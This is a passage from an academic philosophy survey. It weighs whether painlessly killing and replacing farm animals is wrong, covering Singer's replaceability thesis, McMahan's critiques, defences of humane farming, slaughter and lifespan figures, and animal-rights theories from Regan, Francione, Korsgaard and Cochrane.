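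In the 1979 edition of *Practical Ethics*, Singer suggested applying the total view to beings that are not self-conscious and the prior-existence view to those that are. Persson (1995), in *Peter Singer on why persons are irreplaceable*, notes that Singer dropped this suggestion in the 1993 edition and relied instead on preference utilitarianism. He argued that killing someone who wants to go on living frustrates an important desire, which creating another person doesn't satisfy.

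The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart had objected to this in a review of the first edition. Preference utilitarians allow some people's desires to outweigh those of others, even the desire to live. Hart asked, "why cannot they be outweighed by new preferences created to take their place?" If we kill a man who wants to live and create a woman who wants to live just as much, and she gets what she wants, there seem to be as many satisfied desires as before.

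Singer answered that satisfying a desire someone already has is good, but creating a desire in order to satisfy it usually isn't. We don't make ourselves thirsty just because there is plenty of water in the house. We may take a walk to work up an appetite for a good dinner, but only because we already want the pleasure of eating it. He proposed that each new desire is like a debt that is cleared when the desire is satisfied. Satisfying the woman's desire to live only clears the debt that her desire created, so it doesn't make up for the man's frustrated desire.

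This account also explains why most of us think it wrong to have a child who will be miserable but don't think we have to have a child who will be happy. We can't satisfy the miserable child's desires, so those debts remain, while satisfying the happy child's desires only cancels the debts they created. But even a very happy child will die with a few desires unsatisfied, so the account implies that it would have been better never to have had the child and, as Singer admits, that it would have been better if none of us had been born.

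Singer imagined one universe with no conscious beings and another full of people who enjoy love, friendship, meaningful work and great music, though they are mortal and don't get everything they want. He thought the second was obviously better. So in the 2011 edition of *Practical Ethics*, he added that some things are good whether or not anyone wants them, perhaps including pleasure, love and knowledge. On this view, the goodness of a new child's life can make up for its unsatisfied desires.

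### McMahan's objections

McMahan thinks that both the debt account and this repair fail. He grants that the account suits conditional desires, such as the wish for painkillers, but argues that it doesn't suit the categorical desires that give people a reason to live. Even thirst isn't always a good example of a desire that fits the account, since he says that drinking when very dehydrated can be an intense pleasure.

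We begin life with no desires. If each desire we acquire is a debt, satisfying it only brings us back to where we started, and frustrating it leaves us worse off. Our desires could then make our lives bad but never good, so if satisfying desires is what makes a life go well, no life could be worth living. A preference utilitarian therefore has to say that acquiring a desire and satisfying it can be a positive good. But if that is good for someone who already exists, it should also be good when we create the person who will have the desire, which raises Hart's question again.

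Singer might say that new desires are good for us because we already want to have a good life. McMahan replies that this only moves the difficulty. On the debt account, a good life consists in satisfying the desires we already have, so it is unclear why we should want more desires, which might go unsatisfied. He adds that striving for things is part of being happy, and quotes Bertrand Russell's remark that being without some of what one wants is an "indispensable part of happiness".

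He objects that the repair leads to a dilemma. If the impersonal goods in a new life, such as love and pleasure, can outweigh frustrated desires, then it is all right to have children, even though some of their desires will never be satisfied. But enough of these goods in the lives of new people can also outweigh the 40-year-old's desire to live, so he is replaceable. If no amount of impersonal good can make up for a frustrated desire, the 40-year-old is protected, but it is wrong to have children, because nothing in a child's life can make up for the desires it will never satisfy.

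One might try to avoid this problem by giving the desire to live great but not unlimited weight. That would stop us from replacing one person with one other, but not with a large enough number of people. Singer had conceded a similar point in 2011, when the philosopher Leslie Francis objected that credits can outweigh a debt. He said that his argument ruled out replacing a person with somebody equally well off, but didn't show that we could never justify killing someone to make way for a much better life.

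McMahan also considers whether Singer could return to the prior-existence view for desires, on which we should satisfy the desires of beings who exist or will exist anyway. As an account of all our reasons about desires, this view would imply that a new being's desires give us no reason against creating it, even if it would be utterly miserable and never satisfy any of them. McMahan suggests a better version, which drops the debt account, gives priority to the desires of those who exist independently of our choice, and uses impersonal reasons to explain why we shouldn't create miserable beings. This version would permit having children and would almost never permit killing one person to make room for another. But it would still permit killing a person to make room for a large enough number of new lives, even if those were the lives of happy animals.

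### Singer's later view

Singer has since given up preference utilitarianism. In *The Point of View of the Universe* (2014), he and Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek defend hedonistic utilitarianism, the view that only pleasure and the absence of pain ultimately matter. Zuolo's *What's the Point of Self-consciousness?* (2016) quotes them as saying that for a hedonist the distinction between self-aware beings and others is "not intrinsically significant". They say that killing humans is still generally worse than killing animals, because it is likely to cause more unhappiness among those close to the victim and more fear among other people that they too will be killed.

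Neither reason applies to the 40-year-old in our example, since he dies in his sleep and nobody is left to mourn him. If his killer also keeps the death secret, nobody will be afraid. He loses 1,200 units, and a new child would have 2,400. So if his death were the only way for the child to exist, a hedonist who accepts the total view would have to approve of killing him. Zuolo argues that neither of Singer's theories can rule out killing people in secret, which is an old problem for utilitarians.

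Delon says the change to hedonism deprives Singer of his earlier arguments for treating persons differently. McMahan thinks the change makes no difference, because those arguments had already failed. On his account, it doesn't matter much whether a utilitarian counts pleasures or desires. A utilitarian who counts only effects on those who exist anyway can deny that persons are replaceable, unlike one who wants the greatest total. McMahan describes the 2014 book's discussion of the problem as brief and inconclusive.

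Singer (2025), in *Foreword to the Special Issue of Ethics & Bioethics (in Central Europe)*, disputes little of this. He says McMahan's article in that issue "ably indicates the difficulties" of combining desires with impersonal goods. He explains that he began to doubt preference utilitarianism at about the time the 2011 edition was due. At 79, he would rather work on factory farming, climate change and extreme poverty than answer objections in detail, and he invites younger philosophers to answer them for him.

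### A weaker kind of replacement

McMahan doesn't entirely reject the idea that one individual can replace another. Many people think that if a fetus has an incurable condition that would make the resulting person's life short and hard, the woman has a reason to have an abortion and conceive a different, healthy child. Anyone who thinks this accepts that some humans are replaceable. McMahan adds that if a fetus late in pregnancy is replaceable, a premature baby that is younger and less developed should be too.

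He disagrees with Singer about step 2. He thinks the loss is not wholly impersonal, because the killing frustrates the victim's interest in its future, however weak that interest is. Since he gives such interests priority over possible benefits, a single new life of equal value may not make up for the loss.

With the weights from the last section, the steer's interest in living is worth 18 units and possible benefits count for a tenth of their full value. If we add the two kinds of reason, the case against killing the steer comes to 36 units. The nine new steers would have 180 units of good life, which counts for only 18, so the farmer would need to provide twice as much good to make up for the killing. If we don't add the two kinds of reason, each side comes to 18, and the farmer may go ahead.

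McMahan leaves open whether the two values should be added together, but his view seems to need this. Otherwise the 2,400 units ahead of a healthy newborn would count for only 48, while the same 2,400 units would count for 240 for a child not yet conceived, and it can't be right that a good life matters less once somebody exists to live it. If the values are added, the newborn's life counts for 288, so another equally healthy child, at 240, isn't enough to replace it. But the life of a newborn with a serious condition, who will live twenty years at 15 units a year, counts for only 36. If either this newborn or a new healthy child can live, but not both, McMahan's view favours the healthy child.

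The same weights give the 40-year-old 1,080 units, so one new person, at 240, falls far short of replacing him, but five, at 1,200 in total, would be enough. McMahan recognizes that large numbers are a problem for any view of this form, which is one of his reasons for rejecting utilitarianism. He thinks persons are protected by the constraint against killing them. Because he thinks this constraint protects animals and newborns less, he can accept that they are replaceable in some circumstances while denying that persons ever are in practice.

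### Whether the steer has a complaint

In *Practical Ethics*, Singer held that painlessly killing a merely conscious steer doesn't wrong it, though a farmer who doesn't replace the steer makes the world worse, as does someone who fells a redwood for fun. The farmer still may not treat the steer as he likes, because Singer insisted that the interests of merely conscious beings count, and a steer in pain wants the pain to stop.

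On the prior-existence view, the killing is bad because of the steer's own loss, and no other animal's birth can make up for that loss. This view therefore comes closer to giving the steer a complaint, although enough pleasure for the diners could still make up for the loss. McMahan's reason against the killing is also partly for the steer's own sake, so a complaint could be based on it. But he allows other reasons to outweigh it, and when they do, the farmer may have acted against the steer's interest without wronging it.

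The utilitarians R. M. Hare, who taught Singer, and Gary Varner distinguish the rules we should live by from the calculations that justify those rules. They argue that farmers could live by rules of respect for their animals while the calculations justify killing and replacing the animals. Delon replies that nobody can keep respect for animals separate from the view that they can be replaced, and that such farmers wouldn't value their animals' lives properly even by Hare and Varner's own standards.

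It is also doubtful whether *Practical Ethics* permits killing the steer. In the 1993 edition, according to Zuolo, Singer suggested giving at least chickens, though probably not fish, the benefit of the doubt about self-consciousness. Cattle surely deserve it if chickens do. By 2011, Singer thought that the ability to anticipate the future comes in degrees, and that painlessly killing an animal with a little of this ability is wrong, but less seriously wrong than killing a being with a clearer and longer view of its future. A steer that looks forward to anything would then have some protection against replacement. On the hedonistic view Singer holds now, neither the steer nor the man would have this protection.

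## The defence of humane farming as a whole practice

Singer weighs the steer's lost years against the good years of another animal. Many defenders of humane farming think they don't need this comparison, because the steer itself had two good years that it would never have had if nobody ate beef. Since the farmer bred it only because he meant to kill it, they say we should judge the breeding, the care and the killing together, as one practice that is good for the steer.

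The argument, which philosophers call the logic of the larder, is old. In *The Diner's Defence*, Podgorski quotes Leslie Stephen's 1896 remark that "the pig has a stronger interest than anyone in the demand for bacon." Loren Lomasky is a recent defender of the argument, and Mund quotes his principle that a practice "passes moral muster" if it benefits both human beings and animals.

McMahan thinks people usually state the argument carelessly when they say that existing is better for the steer than never existing, or at least no worse. "Better" compares two conditions of the same animal, and a steer that never exists has no condition to compare. On this reasoning, even an animal in lifelong agony isn't worse off for existing. But we can still say that its life is bad for it, and that a contented steer's life is good for it. McMahan accepts that humane farming is good for the animals in this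 sense, even counting the killing.

Both sides can agree that the life of the steer in our example contained 20 units of good and would have contained 200 if the farmer had spared it. Defenders of the practice compare the 20 units with no life at all, while critics of the killing compare them with the 200.

### What the practice would have to be like

McMahan lists the conditions that benign carnivorism would ideally meet:

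- The animals have lives worth living. They eat well, are safe from predators, can follow their instincts, and do at least as well as their wild counterparts.
- They would not have existed without the practice, and far fewer animals with good lives would have existed.
- They live a considerable part of their natural lifespan before anyone kills them, and the killing is painless.
- The good they lose by dying is comparatively slight.
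- Their loss counts for less because their lives have little psychological unity.
- New animals with equally good lives replace them.
- People generally get more pleasure from eating them than they would from food made of plants.

If a steer lives well but the farmer kills it after a tenth of the life it could have had, it loses nine times as much good as it has enjoyed. The farm therefore falls short of McMahan's ideal, although many people would call it humane.

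Logan's *When Eating Meat is OK* uses a shorter definition. The farmer gives the animals pleasant lives, kills them painlessly after a significant part of their natural lifespan, and would not create them unless he could also kill them for meat. Logan's argument relies heavily on the last condition, which concerns what the farmer is willing to do.

Nick Zangwill goes further and claims that we have a duty to eat well-raised animals. Kappes (2022), in *Feeding Trolls*, quotes his main argument, which compares our relationship with cattle, sheep and chickens to a friendship, though Zangwill concedes that we don't usually eat our friends. He argues that we and these animals have benefited each other for thousands of years, and that this history creates duties, as it does between friends. In his view, the way to benefit farm animals is to go on breeding and eating them, and he calls vegans who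 opt out "selfish free riders".

The official conclusion is milder than this language suggests. It covers only animals whose lives are good overall, and other considerations can outweigh the duty. Kappes objects that even this doesn't follow, because we could benefit domesticated animals without slaughtering them, for instance by keeping hens only for their eggs or by looking after more pets. Zangwill ties the duty to the kinds of animals that the practice has benefited in the past, so keeping a happy dog would not fulfil a duty to sheep. Kappes replies with the example of a dog breed whose inherited illnesses leave its members with lives barely worth living. If we could breed much happier animals of another kind instead, it is hard to believe that we would have a duty to keep breeding the sickly dogs because of our history with them.

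The comparison with friendship also seems to count against the killing. If I owe a friend something because of what we have done for each other, I owe it to him, and I don't repay him by doing something that is bad for him and good for his successors. Zangwill accepts that the killing does not benefit the animal when it happens, but he says it is just because the animal has already had its benefits and now must give something in return.

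### Taking back a gift

McMahan replies that the benefits an animal has already received do not offset the harm of killing it later. If they did, parents would be allowed to kill their children, since they gave them life. Mund adds that, by the same reasoning, we may rob anyone whose life we have saved, as long as we take less than we gave.

In a more elaborate case, Podgorski imagines a culture where parents raise their first two children lovingly, then have more only because they enjoy abusing them. They kill these younger children once they are old enough to fight back, but beat them infrequently enough that their lives are worth living. Theodore, a third child, would not exist without this custom, and he is glad to be alive. It is absurd to conclude that he has no complaint about the beatings. His existence may have depended on his parents' intention to abuse him, but it doesn't depend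 on their carrying it out.

Zangwill answers that history matters more than McMahan allows. He imagines an animal that can suddenly reason and speak for an hour, and uses the time to protest against its slaughter. He thinks we could tell it that it is being selfish. It has had a good life because people eat animals like it, and if every animal escaped, there would be no more such lives. It should play its part in an arrangement that has benefited it, just as a citizen tempted to evade taxes should.

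But tax evasion is unfair to other citizens, who have to pay more or put up with worse roads. If the farmer spares the steer and fewer calves are born next year as a result, no calf is worse off, as McMahan's own point about "better" and "worse" implies. The steer also never had a chance to turn the arrangement down. It is hard to find anyone to whom the talking steer would be unfair, except perhaps the farmer who paid for its feed, and we don't normally think that people may kill someone to recover their expenses.

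### A good plan with a bad last step

A defender may reply that the killing should not be judged alone, since we often accept an unpleasant act as part of a good policy. McMahan responds with a case about nuclear deterrence. Suppose that an enemy is likely to attack, and that threatening to annihilate it in return would very probably prevent the attack. Making the threat could be permissible. But if the threat fails and the enemy attacks, retaliating would kill millions of people for no purpose. So a policy can be permissible even though one of the acts it calls for is not.

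He contrasts this with a machine that retaliates automatically. Programming it is a single act that both deters the enemy and creates a risk of slaughter, and the deterrence may justify the risk. Someone who only threatens to retaliate must still decide later whether to do it, and the farmer is in a similar position. When he comes to kill the steer, it already exists, and nothing he does then can affect whether it gets its two good years. McMahan thinks the farmer must decide by the interests at stake at that moment, and that the steer's interest in living outweighs the diners' interest in eating it.

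Logan thinks the deterrence case lacks a distinctive feature of farming, which is that the farmer would not breed the steer unless he was going to kill it. A country would make its threat even if it were never going to retaliate, because it gets the benefit either way. Logan proposes that a benefit offsets a harmful act and makes it permissible if the benefit outweighs the harm and would not occur without it. The deterrence case doesn't refute this principle, because there the benefit would occur without the harm.

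Logan then changes the case so that it does. A strongman president refuses to look weak, so he will either make a threat he would carry out or do nothing. Each country has a million people, and a nuclear strike kills everyone in the country it hits. Without the threat, there is a 20% chance of a war that destroys one country, so the expected number of deaths is 200,000. With the threat, the chance of war falls to 1%, but war would destroy both countries, so the expected number is 20,000. Logan finds it plausible that it is permissible for the president to make the threat and carry it out.

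Some readers will still object to retaliation because it violates the victims' rights, so Logan adds a case without rights violations. Ella wants to adopt Oliver, a thirteen-year-old in a poor orphanage. She could give him a much better life, but she is devoted to her career and will sometimes dismiss him when he wants to talk. She won't adopt him on any other terms, and nobody else will adopt him, so surely she may adopt him.

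She may adopt Oliver, but this doesn't show that she may dismiss him. If he comes to her upset and she sends him away so that she can finish some work, she treats him badly, and it is a poor excuse that she would not have adopted him if she had expected to behave better. It can be right to begin something even though we know we will do part of it wrongly. Similarly, perhaps the president's people should be glad that he made the threat, but when he carries it out he still kills a million people to no purpose.

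Logan imagines a conscientious farmer who asks for advice before breeding any animals. The farmer can breed none, or he can breed animals that he will kill. Logan leaves out the option of breeding animals and sparing them because this farmer would never choose it. But only the farmer's unwillingness rules it out. By the same reasoning, Angry Alastair could say that his only choices were to slap you today or stab you tomorrow. In a note, Logan grants that what someone would do stops being relevant if he has a duty to do the better thing. McMahan claims that anyone who has bred a steer has a duty not to kill it for a slightly nicer meal, and Logan assumes that the farmer has no such duty.

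It is also unclear how the benefit Logan describes can outweigh the harm of death. If the benefit is the steer's two good years, it comes to 20 units, while the harm on the deprivation view is 180. The farmer would then have to wait until the steer was at least ten before killing it. With McMahan's discount for weak ties to the future, the harm is only 18 units, so the benefit is just large enough. Logan might say instead that the farmer gave the steer a life worth 200 units and took back 180, which leaves it 20 ahead. But then any life with more good than bad would justify the killing, even if the farmer killed the animal after a week, and Logan's requirement that it live a significant part of its natural lifespan would make no difference.

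If every farmer accepted McMahan's conclusion, there would be hardly any beef cattle. People who think that good lives are worth creating will see this as a loss. McMahan gives it little weight because no animal has an interest in coming into existence. But he admits that he can't explain why creating misery should matter so much more than creating happiness.

### People killed at fifty

In McMahan's best-known case against the defence, the world is so full that nobody may have a child until someone dies, and organs for transplant are scarce. People agree to allow some extra births, on condition that doctors painlessly kill these extra people at fifty and give their organs to patients under thirty. The extra people have good lives and would not have existed without the scheme. The patients gain more than the extra people lose, but almost everyone would think the scheme monstrous.

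The obvious answer is that a steer is not a person. Lomasky and Zangwill both say that humans have rights that animals lack, and that benefiting someone doesn't justify violating his rights. McMahan largely agrees. He thinks most of us would allow surgeons to kill a chimpanzee painlessly if its organs would save two five-year-olds, but not to kill one five-year-old to save two others. The organ scheme shows that somebody who has a right not to be killed keeps it even if he owes his existence to a plan to kill him, but McMahan doesn't claim that this settles the matter for cattle.

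Podgorski finds the reply from rights precarious. Defenders of humane farming need the argument about existence only if animals matter enough to be owed some justification, and the argument avoids justifying the organ scheme too only if animals differ from us in exactly the right way. The people in the scheme also receive an enormous benefit, including the rationality that is supposed to give them their rights, and it isn't obvious that no benefit could outweigh a right.

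Mund avoids this dispute by assuming that animals have no rights and looking for counterexamples among animals. In one, humane dairy farmers keep cows that could live happily for twenty years but give milk for only five. Sanctuaries have room for the older cows and would take them at no cost to the farmers. The farmers already make a comfortable living, but they slaughter the cows to make a bit more money. In another, people buy dogs and cats, treat them well, and have them painlessly killed before a long holiday or a house move, then buy new ones when life is quieter. Without the pet trade, these animals would not have had their good lives. Mund still thinks the owners wrong them, and I suspect many people who eat beef would agree.

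A defender could reply that these killings are unnecessary, since dairy farms and the pet trade could continue without them, whereas a beef farm can't continue without slaughter. Mund answers with the case of a shelter that will kill its cats unless he fosters them, and that requires him to declaw each cat before it leaves his care. If he refuses, he gets no more cats, and they die. That may well justify the declawing, but only because of the good it does for later cats, not because this cat has already benefited from being fostered. The same should hold for the steer. If the need to keep the farm going excuses killing it, it does so because of the benefits to future diners and future calves, and the steer's own two good years don't add to the justification.

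Mund doesn't claim to have shown that those years are irrelevant, since they might make the killing less wrong without making it permissible. But he thinks farmers who bred the animal themselves lose whatever excuse this provides, because creating a dependent creature gives them a special responsibility for it. His argument leaves open that a slaughterman, who has no such responsibility, may kill the animal even though the farmer may not.

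### Animals bred to die young

McMahan objects to a separate act of killing, so his objection doesn't apply if there is no such act. He imagines a breed of animal with genes that make it die suddenly, in good health, at the age when its meat tastes best. Farmers would rear these animals in comfort and collect the bodies.

If the steer in our example belonged to such a breed, it would still have had 20 units of good and died in its sleep at two, but nobody would have acted against its interests. The farmer could have bred an ordinary steer that would have lived to twenty, but that would have been a different animal. This one could not have lived any longer unless there were an antidote to the gene. (If the farmer had an antidote and withheld it, the question would again be whether he may let the steer die for its beef.) McMahan says it is hard to see what could be wrong with the practice.

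What troubles him is the human parallel. Suppose that instead of killing the extra people at fifty, we gave them genes that would make them die at that age with healthy organs. Nobody would kill them, and they could not have lived longer, yet the proposal still seems wrong. McMahan tries several explanations:

- It may violate their rights. But if any child a couple could have would inherit a defect that is fatal at fifty, it would not be wrong for them to have one, so there seems to be no right to a chance of living longer.
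- We could have created longer-lived people instead. But they would have made the world more crowded without relieving the shortage of organs.
- It may be unequal to create a class of people with shorter lives. McMahan thinks this is an objection but too weak a one, since the inequality is worse for nobody.
- It may use these people for the sake of others. But we could take organs only from those who freely consented, and create enough people to be fairly sure of finding volunteers.

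He doesn't find an explanation that satisfies him, so he can't rule out that the true one applies to animals as well. He does notice that if we discovered a natural gene that killed some people at fifty, we would want to get rid of it, but we might welcome one that killed some breed of animal before old age set in. We would see no more reason to remove that gene than to make mice live as long as elephants. He is not sure we should trust this reaction.

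Višak considers the opposite intuition, that breeding animals to drop dead at a certain age would wrong them just as much as killing them at that age, and argues that it is hard to justify. She attributes it to McMahan, though his article seems to me to lean the other way. Defending it, she says, would require a plausible theory of when it is wrong to create one individual and not another, and an account of welfare that deals sensibly with differences in lifespan between species and breeds. Great Danes, for example, usually die several years younger than small terriers. If breeding a short-lived steer wrongs it, breeding Great Danes seems to wrong the puppies too, although none of them could have been a terrier.

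In *The New Animal Debate*, the introduction to *Duty and the Beast*, Lamey accepts that eating animals of this kind could be permissible, but says it would be speciesist to allow such animals and forbid similarly modified humans. This position is consistent, but few readers will feel more comfortable about the humans because of it, and some will begin to feel less comfortable about the animals. Nobody can yet breed such animals, so the case does not help defend farmers who have to kill their animals.

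### The person who buys the beef

Podgorski defends people who eat meat, but not the farmers who produce it. He thinks we may eat some meat even if we assume that animals have the same moral status as humans, that their deaths are as bad for them as ours are for us, and that no farm is morally acceptable.

Buying meat can't harm the animal it came from, which is already dead, but it raises demand, and farmers respond by producing more. One chicken makes no difference to most producers, but if every ten-thousandth purchase leads them to raise another ten thousand birds, each purchase adds about one bird on average. The true figure is somewhat lower because extra demand raises prices. Podgorski cites an estimate that each extra pound of meat people eat adds 0.68 to 0.76 pounds to production. So shoppers contribute to the suffering and death of animals, but almost entirely by causing new animals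 to exist.

Podgorski gives the example of a pig called Dickey. After breeding Dickey, the farmer could have given him more room or let him live. The diner's only choices were to buy pork, in which case Dickey would live and die as he did, or not to buy it, in which case he would never exist. If Dickey's life was worth living, he has a complaint against the farmer but not against the diner.

Podgorski tests this on a human being by returning to Theodore, the abused third child. Suppose an infallible oracle tells you that buying some chocolate will, through a long chain of events, cause Theodore to be born. His parents will abuse him and he will die young, but he will be glad to have lived. Podgorski thinks you may buy the chocolate. Buying it would clearly be wrong, though, if Theodore were going to exist anyway and the purchase would only add to the abuse.

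The case is persuasive about harm, but buying the chocolate doesn't reward Theodore's parents for abusing him, whereas the farmer kills the pig for the money you pay for pork. Podgorski recognises that it may be wrong to reward wrongdoing or to be complicit in it, and he leaves these objections open, though he expects them to be weaker than an objection based on harm.

The defence also depends on when people buy. Diners who buy the steer's beef after it is dead affect only steers not yet bred. But some small farms sell shares of a living animal before slaughter. If nobody had ordered this steer, it might have gone to the neighbour's field and lived eighteen more years. Those customers may have taken more trouble than most people to find a humane farm, but they can't say that the steer would not have existed without them, so Podgorski's argument does not apply to them.

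The defence doesn't require the farm to be humane. An animal's life can be just worth living even if it is short, includes bad treatment and ends painfully. Podgorski is inclined to think we may buy beef from the worse of two farms so long as the cattle on both have lives worth living. His argument therefore doesn't help to show that humane farmers act rightly. Mund likewise accepts that buyers might not wrong the animals whose existence they cause, but still holds that the people who kill those animals generally wrong them.

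### How close real farms come

Farms fall furthest short on age. The figures below are rough, and 35 years is a generous lifespan for cattle, but on any of them the animals live only a small fraction of the lives they could have:

| | Natural lifespan | Usual age at slaughter | Share of lifespan lived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beef cattle | 20 to 35 years | about 3 years | 9 to 15% |
| Pigs | about 15 years | 6 months | about 3% |
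| Chickens | about 8 years | under 1 year | under 13% |

Other figures are lower still. Podgorski says a typical American beef animal grazes for about seven months, roughly half its life, so it dies at little more than a year old. Kappes gives a lifespan of four to seven months for pigs. Chickens raised for meat usually live only about six weeks, less than 2% of eight years.

Nobody has said exactly how much of a lifespan is "considerable". If a third is enough, farmers would have to keep cattle for at least seven years and pigs for at least five, which is ten times as long as they keep pigs now. Free-range farms give animals more space and better lives, but they don't usually keep them nearly this long. McMahan expects that truly benign meat would become a luxury for the rich. He thinks that would be bad for equality but possibly good on balance, since most people would be healthier if they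 ate less meat.

The killing should also be painless. Slaughterhouses normally stun animals, making them unconscious before they bleed to death. The animal scientist Temple Grandin has designed plants without the loud noises, bright lights and shadows that frighten cattle, so that they walk to the place of slaughter without electric prods. Lamey credits her system with making the vast majority of animals unconscious beforehand, but says it still permits systematic suffering and clearly doesn't meet a standard of no pain. Even if stunning failed only once in a hundred times, a plant that killed a thousand cattle a day would fail to stun ten of them.

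Many large plants stun pigs with carbon dioxide, which takes some seconds to work and is unpleasant to breathe at high concentrations. Pigs commonly gasp and try to escape before they pass out, so they may be distressed even when the equipment works as intended.

Zangwill would say that a bad minute at the end doesn't cancel a good life, and he is surely right. But someone who believes that killing is all right when it causes no pain or fear, which is the belief we are examining, can't ignore that minute. A farmer can do better by having the steer shot unawares in its own field, which spares it the journey to an unfamiliar slaughterhouse. Browning and Veit (2020), in *Is Humane Slaughter Possible?*, stress how much transport and slaughter can affect an animal's welfare over its lifetime. They would not call even the shot in the field humane, because they hold that humane slaughter must do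 no harm at all and that death harms an animal by taking away its future.

Zangwill estimates that at least 5% of meat production comes from animals with good lives. Kappes points out that Zangwill gives no evidence for this beyond the sheep that graze outdoors in New Zealand, which number about 25 million. According to United Nations figures for 2020 that Kappes cites, farmers were keeping about 40 billion mammals and birds at any one time, so New Zealand's sheep make up less than 0.1% of the total.

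About 2 billion animals would need to have good lives to reach 5% of the total. The same figures show 33 billion chickens, 1.5 billion cattle, 1.3 billion sheep, 1.1 billion goats and 950 million pigs. If no pigs or poultry qualified, more than half of all cattle, sheep and goats would have to. That isn't impossible, since many of them live outdoors. Podgorski thinks that, among intensively farmed animals, the case for a life worth living is strongest for American beef cattle, despite branding, castration and the feedlot. He counts hens in battery cages among the worst cases. Some have 67 square inches each, about two-thirds of a sheet of A4.

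The estimate is easier to believe if it refers to the weight of meat, because one steer yields as much meat as a hundred chickens or more. Kappes also argues that we don't need slaughter to give 2 billion animals good lives. We could keep a quarter more laying hens than the present 8 billion and treat them all well, or one person in four could take on an extra pet. Both options assume that somebody would pay for the animals' keep, which farmers pay for by selling meat.

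Even if 5% is right, it is an estimate of how many animals have lives that are good overall, and McMahan's conditions require much more. The New Zealand flocks may well be as contented as Zangwill thinks, but lamb is the meat of young sheep, usually less than a year old, and a lamb slaughtered at six months has not lived a considerable part of its natural lifespan.

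## The view that animals have a right not to be killed

On nearly all the views so far, the farmer may kill the steer if enough good comes of it. The views differ on how much the steer loses and what counts in favor of killing it. Philosophers who believe in animal rights think that weighing these gains and losses can't settle the question. They think the farmer owes it to the steer not to kill it, and that neither the diners' pleasure nor the next calf's good life releases him from that duty.

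### Regan's argument from respect

Singer compared merely conscious animals to vessels, which can be broken without loss as long as their contents are saved. The American philosopher Tom Regan objected that utilitarians think of every individual this way, valuing only the contents. He thought the vessel was valuable too, so filling another cannot make up for breaking one.

Regan (2004) summarizes the argument of *The Case for Animal Rights* (1983) in a new preface. Some animals, like us, have a unified mental life. They perceive, want, remember and anticipate things, and what happens to them matters to them. Regan calls such an individual a subject-of-a-life and says it has inherent value, which doesn't depend on how happy, talented or useful the individual is. All who have inherent value have it equally. It gives them a right to respectful treatment, which forbids others to treat them as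 resources. In particular, the combined benefits to others can't justify deliberately harming one of them.

Regan thinks we need the idea of inherent value to explain moral beliefs we already hold. Slavery would be wrong even if it made a society happier on the whole, but a utilitarian can condemn it only for its results. Kant could condemn it outright, because he held that moral agents are ends in themselves. But his explanation covers only those who can apply moral principles to their own decisions. Young children and some people with severe disabilities can't do this, yet we don't think we may use them as we like. Regan concludes that they have rights because they are subjects of a life, and cattle are subjects of a life too.

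To avoid endless disputes, Regan drew the line at mentally normal mammals aged one or more. This clearly includes the two-year-old steer, but not a pig killed at six months, a chicken, or the newborn in our example. But Regan says only that being a subject-of-a-life is sufficient for inherent value, not that it is necessary, and he later argued that birds qualify and that fish may. He also says that raising "happy" cows is not enough, because the farmer still uses them as resources.

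Regan relies on the premise that death harms the steer, because he says that using animals for food harms them in the course of treating them as resources. But the size of the harm makes no difference, so killing the steer would violate the same right if it had one good year ahead instead of eighteen.

Regan may find it hard to do without the premise. In *Suffering and Moral Status*, McMahan (2021) describes a person who knows that her future holds more bad than good but refuses to let anyone kill her. Killing her might benefit her but would still wrong her, because she has refused. The sleeping steer hasn't refused anything, so if Belshaw is right that a painless death takes nothing from the steer that matters, it is much harder to say what is disrespectful about killing it.

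### Three other arguments for the right

Gary Francione, an American law professor who wants to abolish every use of animals, requires less of an animal than Regan does for it to have rights. He thinks that any sentient being, meaning any that can feel, has a basic right not to be treated as a resource. Abolitionist Approach's *Excerpt from Introduction to Animal Rights* gives his answer to the objection that animals can't understand rights. A human with a severe cognitive disability may not understand them either, but we still think she has the right not to be treated as a resource.

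A right against being used doesn't cover every killing. A farmer who shot a steer because he no longer wanted it, and then buried it, would not be using it. To explain why that killing would wrong the steer, Francione needs his further claim that every sentient being has an interest in continuing to exist. He argues that sentience evolved as a means of staying alive, and he has compared denying this interest to saying that an animal with eyes has no interest in continuing to see.

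Francione's central premise is that death harms animals, and his argument for it is weak. A trait's evolved function needn't be good for the creature that has it. Pain also evolved because it helps animals to survive, but an animal in incurable agony may have no interest in surviving. Belshaw could add that roots keep a tree alive without showing that the tree has an interest in living. Francione would do better to borrow the deprivation view, on which a sentient animal has an interest in living whenever it has good days ahead.

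Christine Korsgaard argues from Kantian premises that the good of animals matters morally, a conclusion Kant rejected. In *Fellow Creatures* (2018), she says that when we pursue something because it is good for us, we treat our own good as something that matters and that others have reason to respect. Much of what we pursue, such as food, comfort and company, is good for us because we are animals, not because we are rational. So we seem to be claiming that our good matters because we are creatures for whom things can be good or bad, and we can't consistently deny that the good of other such creatures matters too. Only rational beings can make moral laws, but those laws can also protect other beings. *Medical Research on Animals and the Question of Moral Standing*, from the Harvard Medical School Center for Bioethics, applies a Kantian view to animal experiments and concludes that we have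 no right to carry out painful, invasive or fatal ones.

Korsgaard also holds that whatever is good must be good for someone. A pleasant afternoon is good for the steer that enjoys it, but the sum of two steers' afternoons isn't good for anybody. If she is right, Singer can't balance the old steer's loss against the new steer's pleasure, because the two can't be added into a common total.

This argument relies mostly on the steer's standing as an end in itself, but that standing protects the steer's life only if going on living is good for the steer. Velleman thinks that a cow's good moments don't add up to anything, so he could agree with Korsgaard that cattle matter for their own sakes and still see no objection to killing them painlessly.

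Alasdair Cochrane, a British political theorist, thinks the size of the harm matters too. In *Animal Rights Without Liberation* (2012), he follows the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, who held that someone has a right when one of their interests is strong enough to give other people a duty. Cochrane argues that animals' interests in avoiding pain and staying alive are strong enough. But he thinks most animals have no such interest in freedom, because they don't form and revise plans for their lives. On his view, we may therefore keep and use animals, provided that we don't make them suffer or kill them. Beef farming can't meet this standard because it involves killing cattle, but a dairy might if it looked after its bull calves and retired cows.

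This resembles McMahan's comparison, in which the steer's interest came to 18 units and the diners' to 1.5. But a right normally protects its holder from being outweighed by many small benefits added together. Each diner has only 0.001 units at stake, so on this understanding 50,000 diners have no stronger case for killing the steer than one diner has.

### A dog in a lifeboat

In his 1983 book, Regan imagined a lifeboat carrying four normal adult humans and a dog, all of whom would die unless one went overboard. He said that it would not be wrong to throw out the dog. Critics have asked ever since how he can say this if the dog has the same inherent value as the humans.

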